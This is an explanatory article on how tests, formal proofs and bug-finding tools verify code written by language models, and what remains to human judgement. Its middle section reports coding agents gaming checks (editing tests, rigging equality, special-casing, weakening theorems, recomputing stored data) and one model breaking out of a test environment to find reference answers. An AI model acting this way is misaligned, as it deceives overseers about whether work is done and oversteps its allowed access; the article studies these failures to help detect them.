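# Verifying Software Written by Language Models: What Tests and Proofs Establish and What Is Left to Human Judgement

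## What tests and proofs can establish about a program

Software verification means establishing that a program does what it should. Programmers can do this by testing, in which they run the program on chosen inputs and look at the results, or by formal verification, in which they treat the program as a mathematical object and prove a theorem about it. Either way, they need something to compare the program with. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, in a form that a machine can check. The user's *intent* is what the user wants, and often nobody has written it down.

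Most programmers have worked without specifications in this strict sense. According to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, testers in industry mostly have no formal description to compare results with, and a person ends up judging the outputs. People also read each other's code before accepting it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives two reasons why both habits are harder to rely on when language models write the code. The models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code looks plausible even when it is wrong, because it compiles, reads well and often passes a few tests. Lahiri argues from how the systems work that these mistakes are harder to spot than those in hand-written code, but offers no measurement. In "vibe coding", a term from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the developer describes what the program should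 do and accepts the result with little or no review.

### One sorting function, several kinds of check

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 post on specifying code for language models, gives two ordinary tests for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order: [1, 3, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], and [1, 0, −5] must become [−5, 0, 1]. Passing both tests establishes only that the function is right on those two lists. A function with a bug that discards repeated values would pass, because neither list contains a repeat, but given [2, 1, 2] it would return [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2].

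A test consists of an input and a *test oracle*, a way to decide whether the output is right. Here the oracle is an expected answer worked out by hand. A machine can quickly generate a million input lists, but a person cannot work out a million answers, so the oracle is usually what limits testing.

*Fuzzing* gets around this with a very simple oracle. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, which are wrong for nearly any program. It might find a sorting function that crashes on the empty list, but it will never find the one that drops repeats, because that function returns a wrong answer without crashing. *A Survey of Modern Compiler Fuzzing* (2023) reports that of 603 bugs researchers collected from deep-learning compilers (programs that translate neural networks into code for particular chips), 25.04% led to a wrong result or a wrong intermediate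 state without a crash.

*Property-based testing* keeps the generated inputs and swaps the crash for a general rule. The rule in the Imperial College post is that each element of the output must be no greater than the next one. In the vocabulary of verification this is a *postcondition*, something the function must guarantee about its output. (A *precondition* is what a function may assume about its input. Binary search, for example, may assume that somebody has already sorted the list.)

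This postcondition is too easy to satisfy. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The function that drops repeats also meets it. A specification that accepts some wrong behaviour is called a *weak specification*. Generating more inputs would not expose either function, but either of the two hand-written tests would have caught the one that returns the empty list.

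The repair is a second condition: the output must be a rearrangement of the input. For an input list *a* and an output list *b* of length *n*, the full postcondition is

- *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*i*+1] for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 2, and
- every number occurs in *b* exactly as many times as it occurs in *a*.

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, defines a correct sorting algorithm by the same two requirements. The counting in the second line is necessary because, if the line required only that the same values appear in both lists, the function that drops repeats would pass again. The opposite mistake is an *overstrict specification*, one that rejects some correct behaviour. If the first line used "<" instead of "≤", for example, the specification would reject [1, 2, 2], the correct answer for [2, 1, 2].

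The repaired postcondition allows exactly one output for each input when the program sorts whole numbers, but it can allow several when the program sorts customer records by surname. Two customers called Smith may come out in either order, and only the user can say whether that matters. The postcondition also doesn't limit running time, so a sort that is too slow to use can still satisfy it.

Programmers can also use a postcondition outside testing. A *runtime check* evaluates it each time the function runs in real use. This covers exactly the inputs that arrive, including those no tester thought of, but it slows the program down and detects a fault only after it has occurred. A *proof* covers every input that satisfies the precondition, before anyone runs the program. The same written postcondition can serve for both. *Specification and Verification* (Barnett, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2011)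 describes Spec#, an extension of the language C# whose compiler turns a programmer's contracts into runtime checks while a separate verifier tries to prove them.

The two faulty functions fare very differently depending on the check and on the postcondition behind it:

| Check | Inputs covered | Function that drops repeats | Function that returns an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two example tests | Two lists | Passes | Fails |
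| Fuzzing for crashes | The generated lists | Passes | Passes |
| Property-based test, order only | The generated lists | Passes | Passes |
| Property-based test, both conditions | The generated lists | Fails once a list has a repeat | Fails once a list is non-empty |
| Runtime check, both conditions | Every list that arrives in use | Fails at the first repeat | Fails at the first non-empty list |
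| Proof, order only | All lists | A valid proof exists | A valid proof exists |
| Proof, both conditions | All lists | No proof exists | No proof exists |

The sixth row is the one to keep in mind. A machine-checked proof about a useless function can be entirely valid.

### How the proof tools work

Two kinds of tool produce most machine-checked proofs about programs. One kind, the verifier, works on annotated code. Examples are Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The programmer writes the precondition and postcondition next to the function and gives each loop an *invariant*, a statement that must hold before and after every pass. The verifier then converts the code and annotations into logical formulas called verification conditions. If these are all true, the code meets its specification (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, *Clover*,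 2024).

Take a sort that works through an array from left to right, moving each element into its place among those already handled. A suitable invariant is "the first *i* elements are in order, and the whole array is a rearrangement of the original". The verifier then has three things to establish:

- The invariant holds at the start, when *i* is 0. This is trivial, as zero elements are always in order.
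- If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds after that pass, with *i* one larger.
- When the loop stops, *i* equals the length of the array, and the invariant then implies the postcondition.

This is mathematical induction on the number of passes. The verifier sends the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula false. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the formula holds for every array of every length. If the solver stops without an answer, the programmer learns little, since the code may be wrong or the invariant may just need another clause.

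Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (called Coq until recently) require more work from the user but can handle almost any mathematics. Software Foundations, for example, defines sorting as a recursive function that sorts everything after the first element, then inserts the first element where it belongs. The proof starts with a lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. The empty list is ordered, and by the lemma each insertion keeps it ordered, so the function correctly orders lists of every length. A similar argument shows that no element gets lost or added. The user enters such arguments as *tactics*, commands that each carry out a small step. The proof assistant uses these to build a complete formal proof, and a small component called the *kernel* checks every step of it. The kernel rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter whether a person or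 a language model wrote the tactics.

The phrasing of a specification considerably affects how much work the proofs take. The textbook also gives a second definition of "in order", which compares every pair of positions instead of only neighbours. The two definitions are equivalent, but proofs with the neighbour version are much easier. Students using the textbook prove the equivalence to validate the specification, which is sensible because two differently worded definitions are less likely to contain the same mistake.

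### Why proofs were rare

seL4, one of the two best-known historical examples of a program proved correct, shows how much work such a proof used to take. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification prescribes. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and the rest on research, tools and libraries. It is 200,000 lines long and written for the proof assistant Isabelle.

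The team found 144 defects in the C code during verification, many of them simple typing errors. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had already exposed 16 others before verification began in earnest. Re-verifying the code after changes also took a lot of work. A simple new system call took one day to design and implement and up to a week to re-verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces required between one and a half and two person-years of re-verification.

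CompCert, the other example, is a compiler for most of the C language. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes a proof that the machine code CompCert generates behaves as the source program specifies. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of which were the correctness proof.

Few projects could commit such resources. Language models now do much of the proof writing, as in Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries, discussed in a later section. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has therefore moved to specifications, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Before proving anything about a queue that several processes share, somebody must decide which property is wanted (such as memory safety or first-in, first-out order), whether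 memory allocation can fail, and which operations happen in one indivisible step.

### The assurance gap and its six links

The *assurance gap* is the difference between what the checks on a program establish and what its users need to be true when it runs. A chain of six links connects the two, and each can fail on its own, even for a function as simple as a sort:

1. **Intent to specification.** The user wanted customers with the same surname to stay in their original order, and the specification allows any order.
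2. **Specification to the check actually run.** The requirements document lists both conditions, and the test file checks only the first.
3. **Formal model to code.** The proof concerns a version of the function in Lean, and the company ships a Python version that somebody rewrote by hand.
4. **Proof to proof checker.** A bug in the checker lets it accept an invalid proof.
5. **Code to compiler, runtime and hardware.** The source code is right, and the compiler mistranslates a comparison.
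6. **Assumptions to the real environment.** The proof assumes that nothing else modifies the list during the sort, and another part of the program does.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to the running program. It includes the kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and all stated assumptions.

No proof can establish that a specification captures what the user intended. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof leaves the seL4 kernel with exactly the bugs its specification has, but reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. The seL4 project still warns that users may expect behaviour that none of its proved properties cover. Separately, the user's request may itself be ambiguous.

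Even a good specification can be weakened before the program is checked against it. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent (a language model that works through a task by itself) has an incentive to weaken the theorem if its reward depends on finishing the proof. One way is to add a precondition that no input satisfies. For example, if a sorting function may assume that its input list has negative length, any postcondition can be proved.

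A *formal model* is a mathematical description of a program or system, and it can be incomplete. Tolmach and Klaus note that a language model writing a formal model of a program may omit an error path, and every proof about the formal model will still hold. They prefer a mechanical translation with a defined meaning for each construct. A safeguard that takes less work is to run the formal model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which catches some mismatches but doesn't prove that there are none.

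The builders of CompCert and seL4 worried least about the proof checker. Leroy lists what users of CompCert still had to trust: the formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turned the Coq development into a running compiler, and Coq itself. He considers Coq probably the least concern and the language definitions perhaps the most delicate. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* has the same emphasis, and also shows that such a list can be shortened. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, which removes that assumption. The proof still doesn't cover about 340 lines of ARM assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, or the hardware.

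The environment is harder to specify. The seL4 proofs assume that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel, and the proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing.

These links have failed in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three research systems with machine-checked proofs, each of which coordinates several servers over a network. Two bugs were in specifications and three were in the verification tools, and two of those three bugs could let incorrect programs pass verification. The other eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk. One system relied on the network never losing messages but used a protocol that can lose them, so a single lost message could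 leave a server permanently out of date.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bug in the proved protocols themselves, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. They acknowledge that three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. Still, the faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing toolkit that the researchers aimed at those components detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

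## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

When a test suite is the only check on a program, wrong code can get through in two ways. The programmer may make an honest mistake on an input that no test covers, as with the sorting function that drops repeated values. Or the programmer may write code only to pass the tests. Someone who has seen the two example tests for that function could write code that recognises [1, 3, 2] and [1, 0, −5], returns the expected answers and does nothing useful with any other list. Adding a test list that contains a repeated value exposes the honest mistake, but a programmer who can see the new test can hard-code its answer too.

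Coding agents produce both kinds of failure. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the first an "evaluation gap", in which the test suite fails to enforce a stated requirement. The second is *reward hacking*, in which the search for a better score settles on a program because it exploits something the requirements or test conditions left out. This requires no intent to deceive, since an agent that keeps revising its code until the suite accepts it will tend to end up with code that passes, whether or not it does the task.

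### Tests that contradict the task

An ordinary benchmark counts both honest and rigged solutions as passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes them by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. An agent can then pass only by violating the description, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate, and the ideal score is 0%.

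The tasks were 103 hard algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. Each task has two impossible versions. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a test that required *f*(2) = 4 now requires *f*(2) = 5. In the "conflicting" version, the suite includes both tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered suite on the project's original fix and on an empty patch, and discarded the task if either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not run this check there.

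The agents could read and edit the test files and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failed tests. Zhong and colleagues instructed them to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if the tests conflicted with the description.

The experiment tested eight language models, all from 2025. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The agents cheated far less on the algorithmic problems (2.9% for GPT-5 on the one-off version). The difference doesn't seem to be due to SWE-bench tasks being harder, because within SWE-bench the agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

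Zhong and colleagues found four methods in the transcripts:

- **Editing the tests.** Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion and added a comment justifying the new version.
- **Rigging the comparison.** GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that counts as equal to any string, so one value could match two different strings.
- **Keeping hidden state.** Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different database name on the second call.
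- **Special-casing.** The code recognises the test and returns what that test expects.

The mix varied by developer. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. A defence against one method therefore protects much better against some language models than others, as the results for several changes to the set-up show:

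| Change | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Cheating falls close to zero | Agents solve fewer of the original, solvable tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Editing no longer works, which helps most with Claude Opus 4.1 | The other three methods still work |
| Let the agent flag the task for a person and exit | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
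| Stricter prompt, conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1% | o3 still cheats on 33% |
| Stricter prompt, conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1 falls only from 55% to 50% |
| Have a language model read the transcripts | It detects 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench | It detects 42–65% on SWE-bench |

Before the exit option was added, the agents already had instructions to stop if the tests were wrong, but the loop kept returning failed tests and prompting them to try again. Once they had an exit that ended the task, the two OpenAI models mostly took it.

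The impossible tasks are artificial, so the rates describe what agents do when honest work cannot succeed. Most real tasks aren't like that, but cheating occurs on solvable tasks too. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that their monitors had flagged on the *unaltered* benchmarks, and most of these showed real cheating. An agent that follows the test over the description may also be guessing wrong about which to trust, since a test in a real project is sometimes more up to date. GPT-5's sensitivity to the wording of the prompt fits this explanation, but a class that equals every string does not, because nobody could want that behaviour.

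### Whether newer language models cheat less

The language models tested in ImpossibleBench are now more than a year old, and the results give mixed evidence on whether their successors will cheat less. On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable language models generally cheated more often. Among the Claude models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models showed less improvement.

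Evaluators also define cheating differently, so their rates can't be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly prohibited by the rules, which covers much more than gaming tests. It uses a language model to find such actions in transcripts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, which seems right given how much the monitors in ImpossibleBench missed on SWE-bench.

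Some small experiments find no gaming. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) responds to a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer planted an already approved test hack in a code repository and ran the agent Claude Code there 200 times. No run copied the hack, but none removed it either, so a rigged test that gets into a project may well stay there.

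### Re-examining patches that passed SWE-bench

In the original SWE-bench, the agent never sees the tests that decide its score. As Epoch AI describes the procedure, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The benchmark then applies the agent's patch and runs the tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with a selection of those that passed before and should still pass. Hidden tests are much harder to game, so when a bad patch passes, the more likely cause is that the tests check too little.

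One way to look for such patches is to run more tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks from which people had already removed vague descriptions and tests that rejected valid fixes.

Another way is to ask the people who would have to maintain the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five language models, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a language model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR attributes the shortfall to noise in the maintainers'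 judgement and divides every acceptance rate by 68% to adjust for it. For example, a language model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Patches that failed the tests were rarely valid. The maintainers looked at 31 of them, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

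The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The first two are mistakes that the tests missed. The tests were not designed to measure the third, and a patch can behave exactly as required while ignoring the project's conventions. METR's gap therefore overstates how much wrong behaviour got past the tests. The 7.8% figure probably understates it, because the developers' own tests also cover only a sample of possible inputs.

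METR's number may also not apply to current agents. The newest language model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each agent had one attempt with no feedback from a reviewer, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers had to work without the automated checks they normally use.

### The database that recomputed its data

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a story from a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed the tests, but the database no longer stored data. In this story the agent exploited the tests with no sign that anyone had made the task impossible.

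*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, May 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, describes Jitskit, a system in which several agents plan, write, test and revise a database from scratch to make it as fast as possible for one workload. The databases are key-value stores, which save a value under a key and return it on request. The central correctness rule is that reading a key must return the last value written to it.

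In one run, the throughput of an agent's key-value store jumped about sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress. A human reviewer was surprised, read the code and found a random-number generator in the function that reads values. The test data came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark, which computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The returned bytes were correct, so the tests passed.

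The store was fast because keeping seeds instead of values let the whole workload fit in memory, which avoided slow reads from disk. In the paper's main YCSB set-up, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB, while the same number of seeds takes up 4 GB.

Lorica's version is therefore a little too strong for this run, because the store did keep a seed for each key. It better fits another hack in the same paper, in which the store kept one bit per key, made up the values when they were requested, and reported a 37-fold gain. Both were research runs, and no user lost any data.

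Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, attribute the failure to requirements that did not say the store must preserve arbitrary values and to a benchmark that used predictable ones. But the requirements may already have covered arbitrary values. If "reading a key must return the last value written" applies to *all* values, it rules out the trick, because the store could not reconstruct a customer's photograph from a benchmark seed. On this reading, the failure lies in the second link of the assurance gap, between the specification and the check that was run. It would have been impossible to prove that the store followed the rule for all values, but a proof that assumed values come from YCSB could have succeeded.

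Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values in each run, and testing whether the data survives a restart. Jitskit also has an auditor, an agent that periodically reads the code for such tricks and writes new tests against them. In a run on data from Meta, it caught a store that used each key directly as a position in an array, which worked only because the benchmark's keys were consecutive whole numbers. Replacing this with a proper index reduced throughput by 17%.

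The auditor also missed some faults. One let a reader see a half-written value in 3 of 675 million reads. Ten audits of the code failed to find it, but large-scale testing did. Liu and colleagues list this fault among the reward hacks, but it looks much more like an honest concurrency mistake. A reward hack and an honest mistake can be hard to tell apart from the outside when the mistake also makes the program faster.

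### Are more tests and hidden tests enough?

Good evidence partly supports the objection that the suites were bad and that developers should write more tests and hide them. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench, unpredictable values defeat the seed trick, and the half-written reads turned up only because the suite was so large.

Hiding the tests mostly prevents the second failure but not the first, because it doesn't make the tests more thorough. The agents in METR's study had not seen the tests that decided whether their patches passed, and maintainers still rejected about half of the passing patches.

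Tests are also difficult to keep hidden. An agent that submits repeatedly learns something about the test suite from every score and error message, so Krentsel and colleagues want the final evaluation to use inputs withheld from development. Agents may also search for the answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of the company Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's reference solutions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found leaked solutions and agents gaming the grader in its own evaluations.

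More tests catch a failure only if a person or tool comes up with a test for it. The reviewer at Berkeley read the code because a sixfold gain was suspicious, and a 5% gain might not have attracted attention. Even the stores that passed every test were not ready for real use. None of them reclaimed space from old data, because a 30-second benchmark never fills the disk. One silently dropped writes if it had to search more than 64 positions for a free slot, with a comment in the code that this "should be extremely rare".

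A longer benchmark would expose the first problem. The second occurs when skipping a rare case improves the score and no test covers that case. Liu and colleagues think richer testing may not be enough for this problem and some form of verification is probably necessary. I think they are right, although agents can also satisfy a proof checker without proving much. Stanford's *VeriBench* describes Lean files that compile while their key theorems remain unproved.

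In the database run, automated tests checked that reads returned the last value written, but only on predictable data. Nobody checked arbitrary values until a suspicious speed-up led a person to read the code. For the SWE-bench patches, a machine ran a selection of tests and METR's maintainers judged the code by reading it, but nobody checked how the patches behaved in real use. In ImpossibleBench, automated tests determined which agents passed and people read some of the transcripts, but nobody confirmed that every altered LiveCodeBench task was impossible.

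## Finding bugs when nobody has written down the right answer

Fuzzing for crashes misses *logic bugs*, in which a program keeps running and returns a wrong result that looks normal. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports one in aws-lambda-powertools, a toolkit for Amazon's cloud. A function that should have split a table of five entries into chunks of two, two and one instead returned the first two entries three times. Each chunk looked fine by itself, so only someone who knew that the chunks should add up to the original table could see the fault.

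In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term *general oracle* for a program's true intended behaviour. Finding a logic bug requires at least some knowledge of that behaviour, which someone or something has to supply.

### Inferring the rule from the code

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tests whether language models can work out the missing rules by themselves. The researchers call these rules *invariants*, a broader use of the term than in the loop invariants used in proofs. The test set contained 21 logic bugs that were disclosed between 2016 and 2026 and that developers had already fixed. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli.

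The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had to infer the rule in the "blind" trials and was given the rule in the "informed" trials. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each method had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input made the old and fixed versions return different results.

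| Method | How it looks for a bug | Found blind | Found informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | An agent reads the code, guesses where it breaks a rule and tests the guess | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | The language model tries to argue that the code always obeys the rule, and a step that fails points to a bug | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model | The language model writes checks, and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them | 0 | 1 |
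| Symbolic execution with a language model | An engine runs the code on symbols instead of values and solves for an input that breaks the rule | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |

In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the language model found 13 bugs by reading the source code. The symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them, so it contributed little.

The two simplest methods did best, and Anthropic attributes this to how well language models infer what code is meant to do. The difference between the blind and informed trials fits that explanation. When given the rule, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11 and proofs found 21 instead of 8, so not knowing the rule accounts for most of the bugs they missed in the blind trials. Fuzzing barely improved, probably because a fuzzer still has to find by chance an input that breaks the rule, while a reader can start at a suspicious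 line and work backwards to an input that reaches it.

These scores do not measure false alarms. A run that submitted one good input and 999 useless ones would count as a success. The researchers also assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. The test set is small, and Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that newer language models have memorized some of the old bugs. Memorization may therefore explain part of the progress between generations. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) found one bug, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) found 15.

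Memory can't explain bugs that nobody had reported. The runs on the old code turned up 316 bugs outside the test set, of which 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The researchers also looked for new bugs in other software:

- In macOS, any local user could change the owner of system files and so gain full control of the machine.
- In Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, an attacker could replace the firmware between the moment of checking and the moment of loading.
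- In Linux, the eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel, had more than a hundred faults. One had been there since 2020. The verifier knew that a certain pointer was never zero and wrongly applied this to a comparison of only 32 bits, which can all be zero when the whole pointer is not.
- The Rust compiler accepted several dozen kinds of program that break the language's safety guarantees.

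Code review found the faults in macOS and Caliptra, and attempted proofs found those in Rust and Linux's eBPF verifier. This matches the benchmark, where proofs did best once the rule was known. Rust and the eBPF verifier have a clear rule (never accept an unsafe program), while the rules for macOS and Caliptra were less obvious.

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line Rust program that reads memory after releasing it. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he had Rust developers confirm the bug before he filed it. Other candidate bugs are still waiting for such checks because he does not want to flood the project with poor reports.

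Fuzzing is still useful alongside language models. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. From April to September 2026, BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. The overlap was 25% according to the bug records and about 60% in separate experiments, so each tool found many that the other did not. Fuzzilli is built for JavaScript engines, and many of the vulnerabilities it looks for cause a crash it can detect. For logic bugs, which may not cause a crash, *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes having a language model write down its assumptions about the code and a fuzzer try to violate them.

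### From documentation to bug report

The agent that found the repeated chunks writes property-based tests for Python packages. Maaz and colleagues instructed it to test only properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it. In 2025, they ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages.

One of the agent's targets was `numpy.random.wald`, a function in the numerical library NumPy. According to its documentation, the function draws samples from a Wald distribution, which produces only positive numbers. From this the agent derived the property that no sample may be negative. It wrote a test that tried means from 10⁸ to 10¹⁵ and drew 1,000 samples for each combination of settings. The test failed with a mean of 10⁸ and a scale of about 1.1. The agent then wrote a short script that reproduces the fault, explained why negative values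 are wrong, and proposed a fix.

The bug was real, but the proposed fix was wrong. It would have replaced each negative sample with zero, which passes the agent's test but leaves the distribution incorrect. As a specification, the property was strong enough to expose the bug but too weak to show whether a fix was correct. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues traced the bug to a calculation that loses nearly all its accuracy when it subtracts two almost equal numbers. They rewrote the formula, and NumPy's maintainers merged the change.

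The agent produced 984 reports. The researchers had a language model score them all, discarded the lowest fifth and reviewed a random 50 of the rest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42–70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Both shares are probably lower among all 984, since the sample excluded the lowest scores. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. An improved scoring guide worked much better as a filter. Of the 21 reports with top marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. Each valid bug cost about $10, excluding the reviewers' time.

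The researchers reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged three patches and rejected one report. The rejected report concerned a function that computes the date of Easter. The agent had tested that the date is always a Sunday, and for the year 2480 the function returned 19 April, which is a Friday in the Gregorian calendar. But the caller had asked for the date in the older Julian calendar, where 19 April 2480 is a Sunday. The maintainers said the behaviour was intended but conceded that it was confusing. Although Easter always falls on a Sunday, the agent's rule did not hold for this function, and generating more inputs could not have settled whether that was a bug.

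### Planting faults to test the tests

A test may also pass because it cannot fail. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a test in code that discards all errors. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug. The test printed in the Easter report has the same flaw, and only the separate script in that report shows the odd date.

*Mutation testing* looks for such weaknesses systematically. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as deleting a line or replacing "<" with "≤", and runs the test suite on the altered version, called a *mutant*. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the suite would probably miss a real bug of the same kind. The two example tests for the sorting function would not kill a mutant that drops repeated values. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. No algorithm can identify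 all of these *equivalent mutants*.

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system called ACH that Meta used in late 2024 to strengthen its privacy tests. It starts from a privacy bug that developers found in the past, and uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B in three steps:

1. The language model writes a similar fault into a piece of code. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and all existing tests still pass.
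2. The language model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original.
3. The language model writes a test, and ACH runs it to confirm that it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

From 10,795 classes (units of code), ACH produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests did not detect. The second step kept 4,660 of them, and the third produced 571 new tests. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, but they judged only 36% of the tests they scored to be relevant to privacy. Of the 571 new tests, 277 executed only lines of code that the existing tests already executed, so a team that judged tests by line coverage, the share of lines they execute, would have discarded them.

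The researchers examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 93 had no planted fault, because they differed from the original only by a comment indicating a bug. ACH now removes such comments before the second step.

Mutation testing assumes that the current program is correct. If the program already mishandles an input, a test that passes on it may require the wrong answer and then fail when the bug is fixed. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) therefore calls passing on the original and killing mutants only "a partial oracle". The same approach can grade assertions, the rules that a programmer places inside the code. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 language model, write assertions for correct programs. The assertions scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26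 for rejecting mutants, so many were too weak to be useful.

### Comparing two programs

*Differential testing* uses a second program as its oracle. A tool runs both programs on the same inputs and reports every difference in their behavior. If the two should behave identically, any difference means at least one is wrong, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Anthropic's benchmark used this method, with the fixed version as the second program. Amazon also uses it for Cedar, which a later section covers.

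Compilers suit this kind of testing because a program should do the same thing before and after compilation. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer describes generating random programs, putting them through part of a compiler and running both versions. A few weeks of this exposed five bugs in one component of LLVM, a widely used compiler framework.

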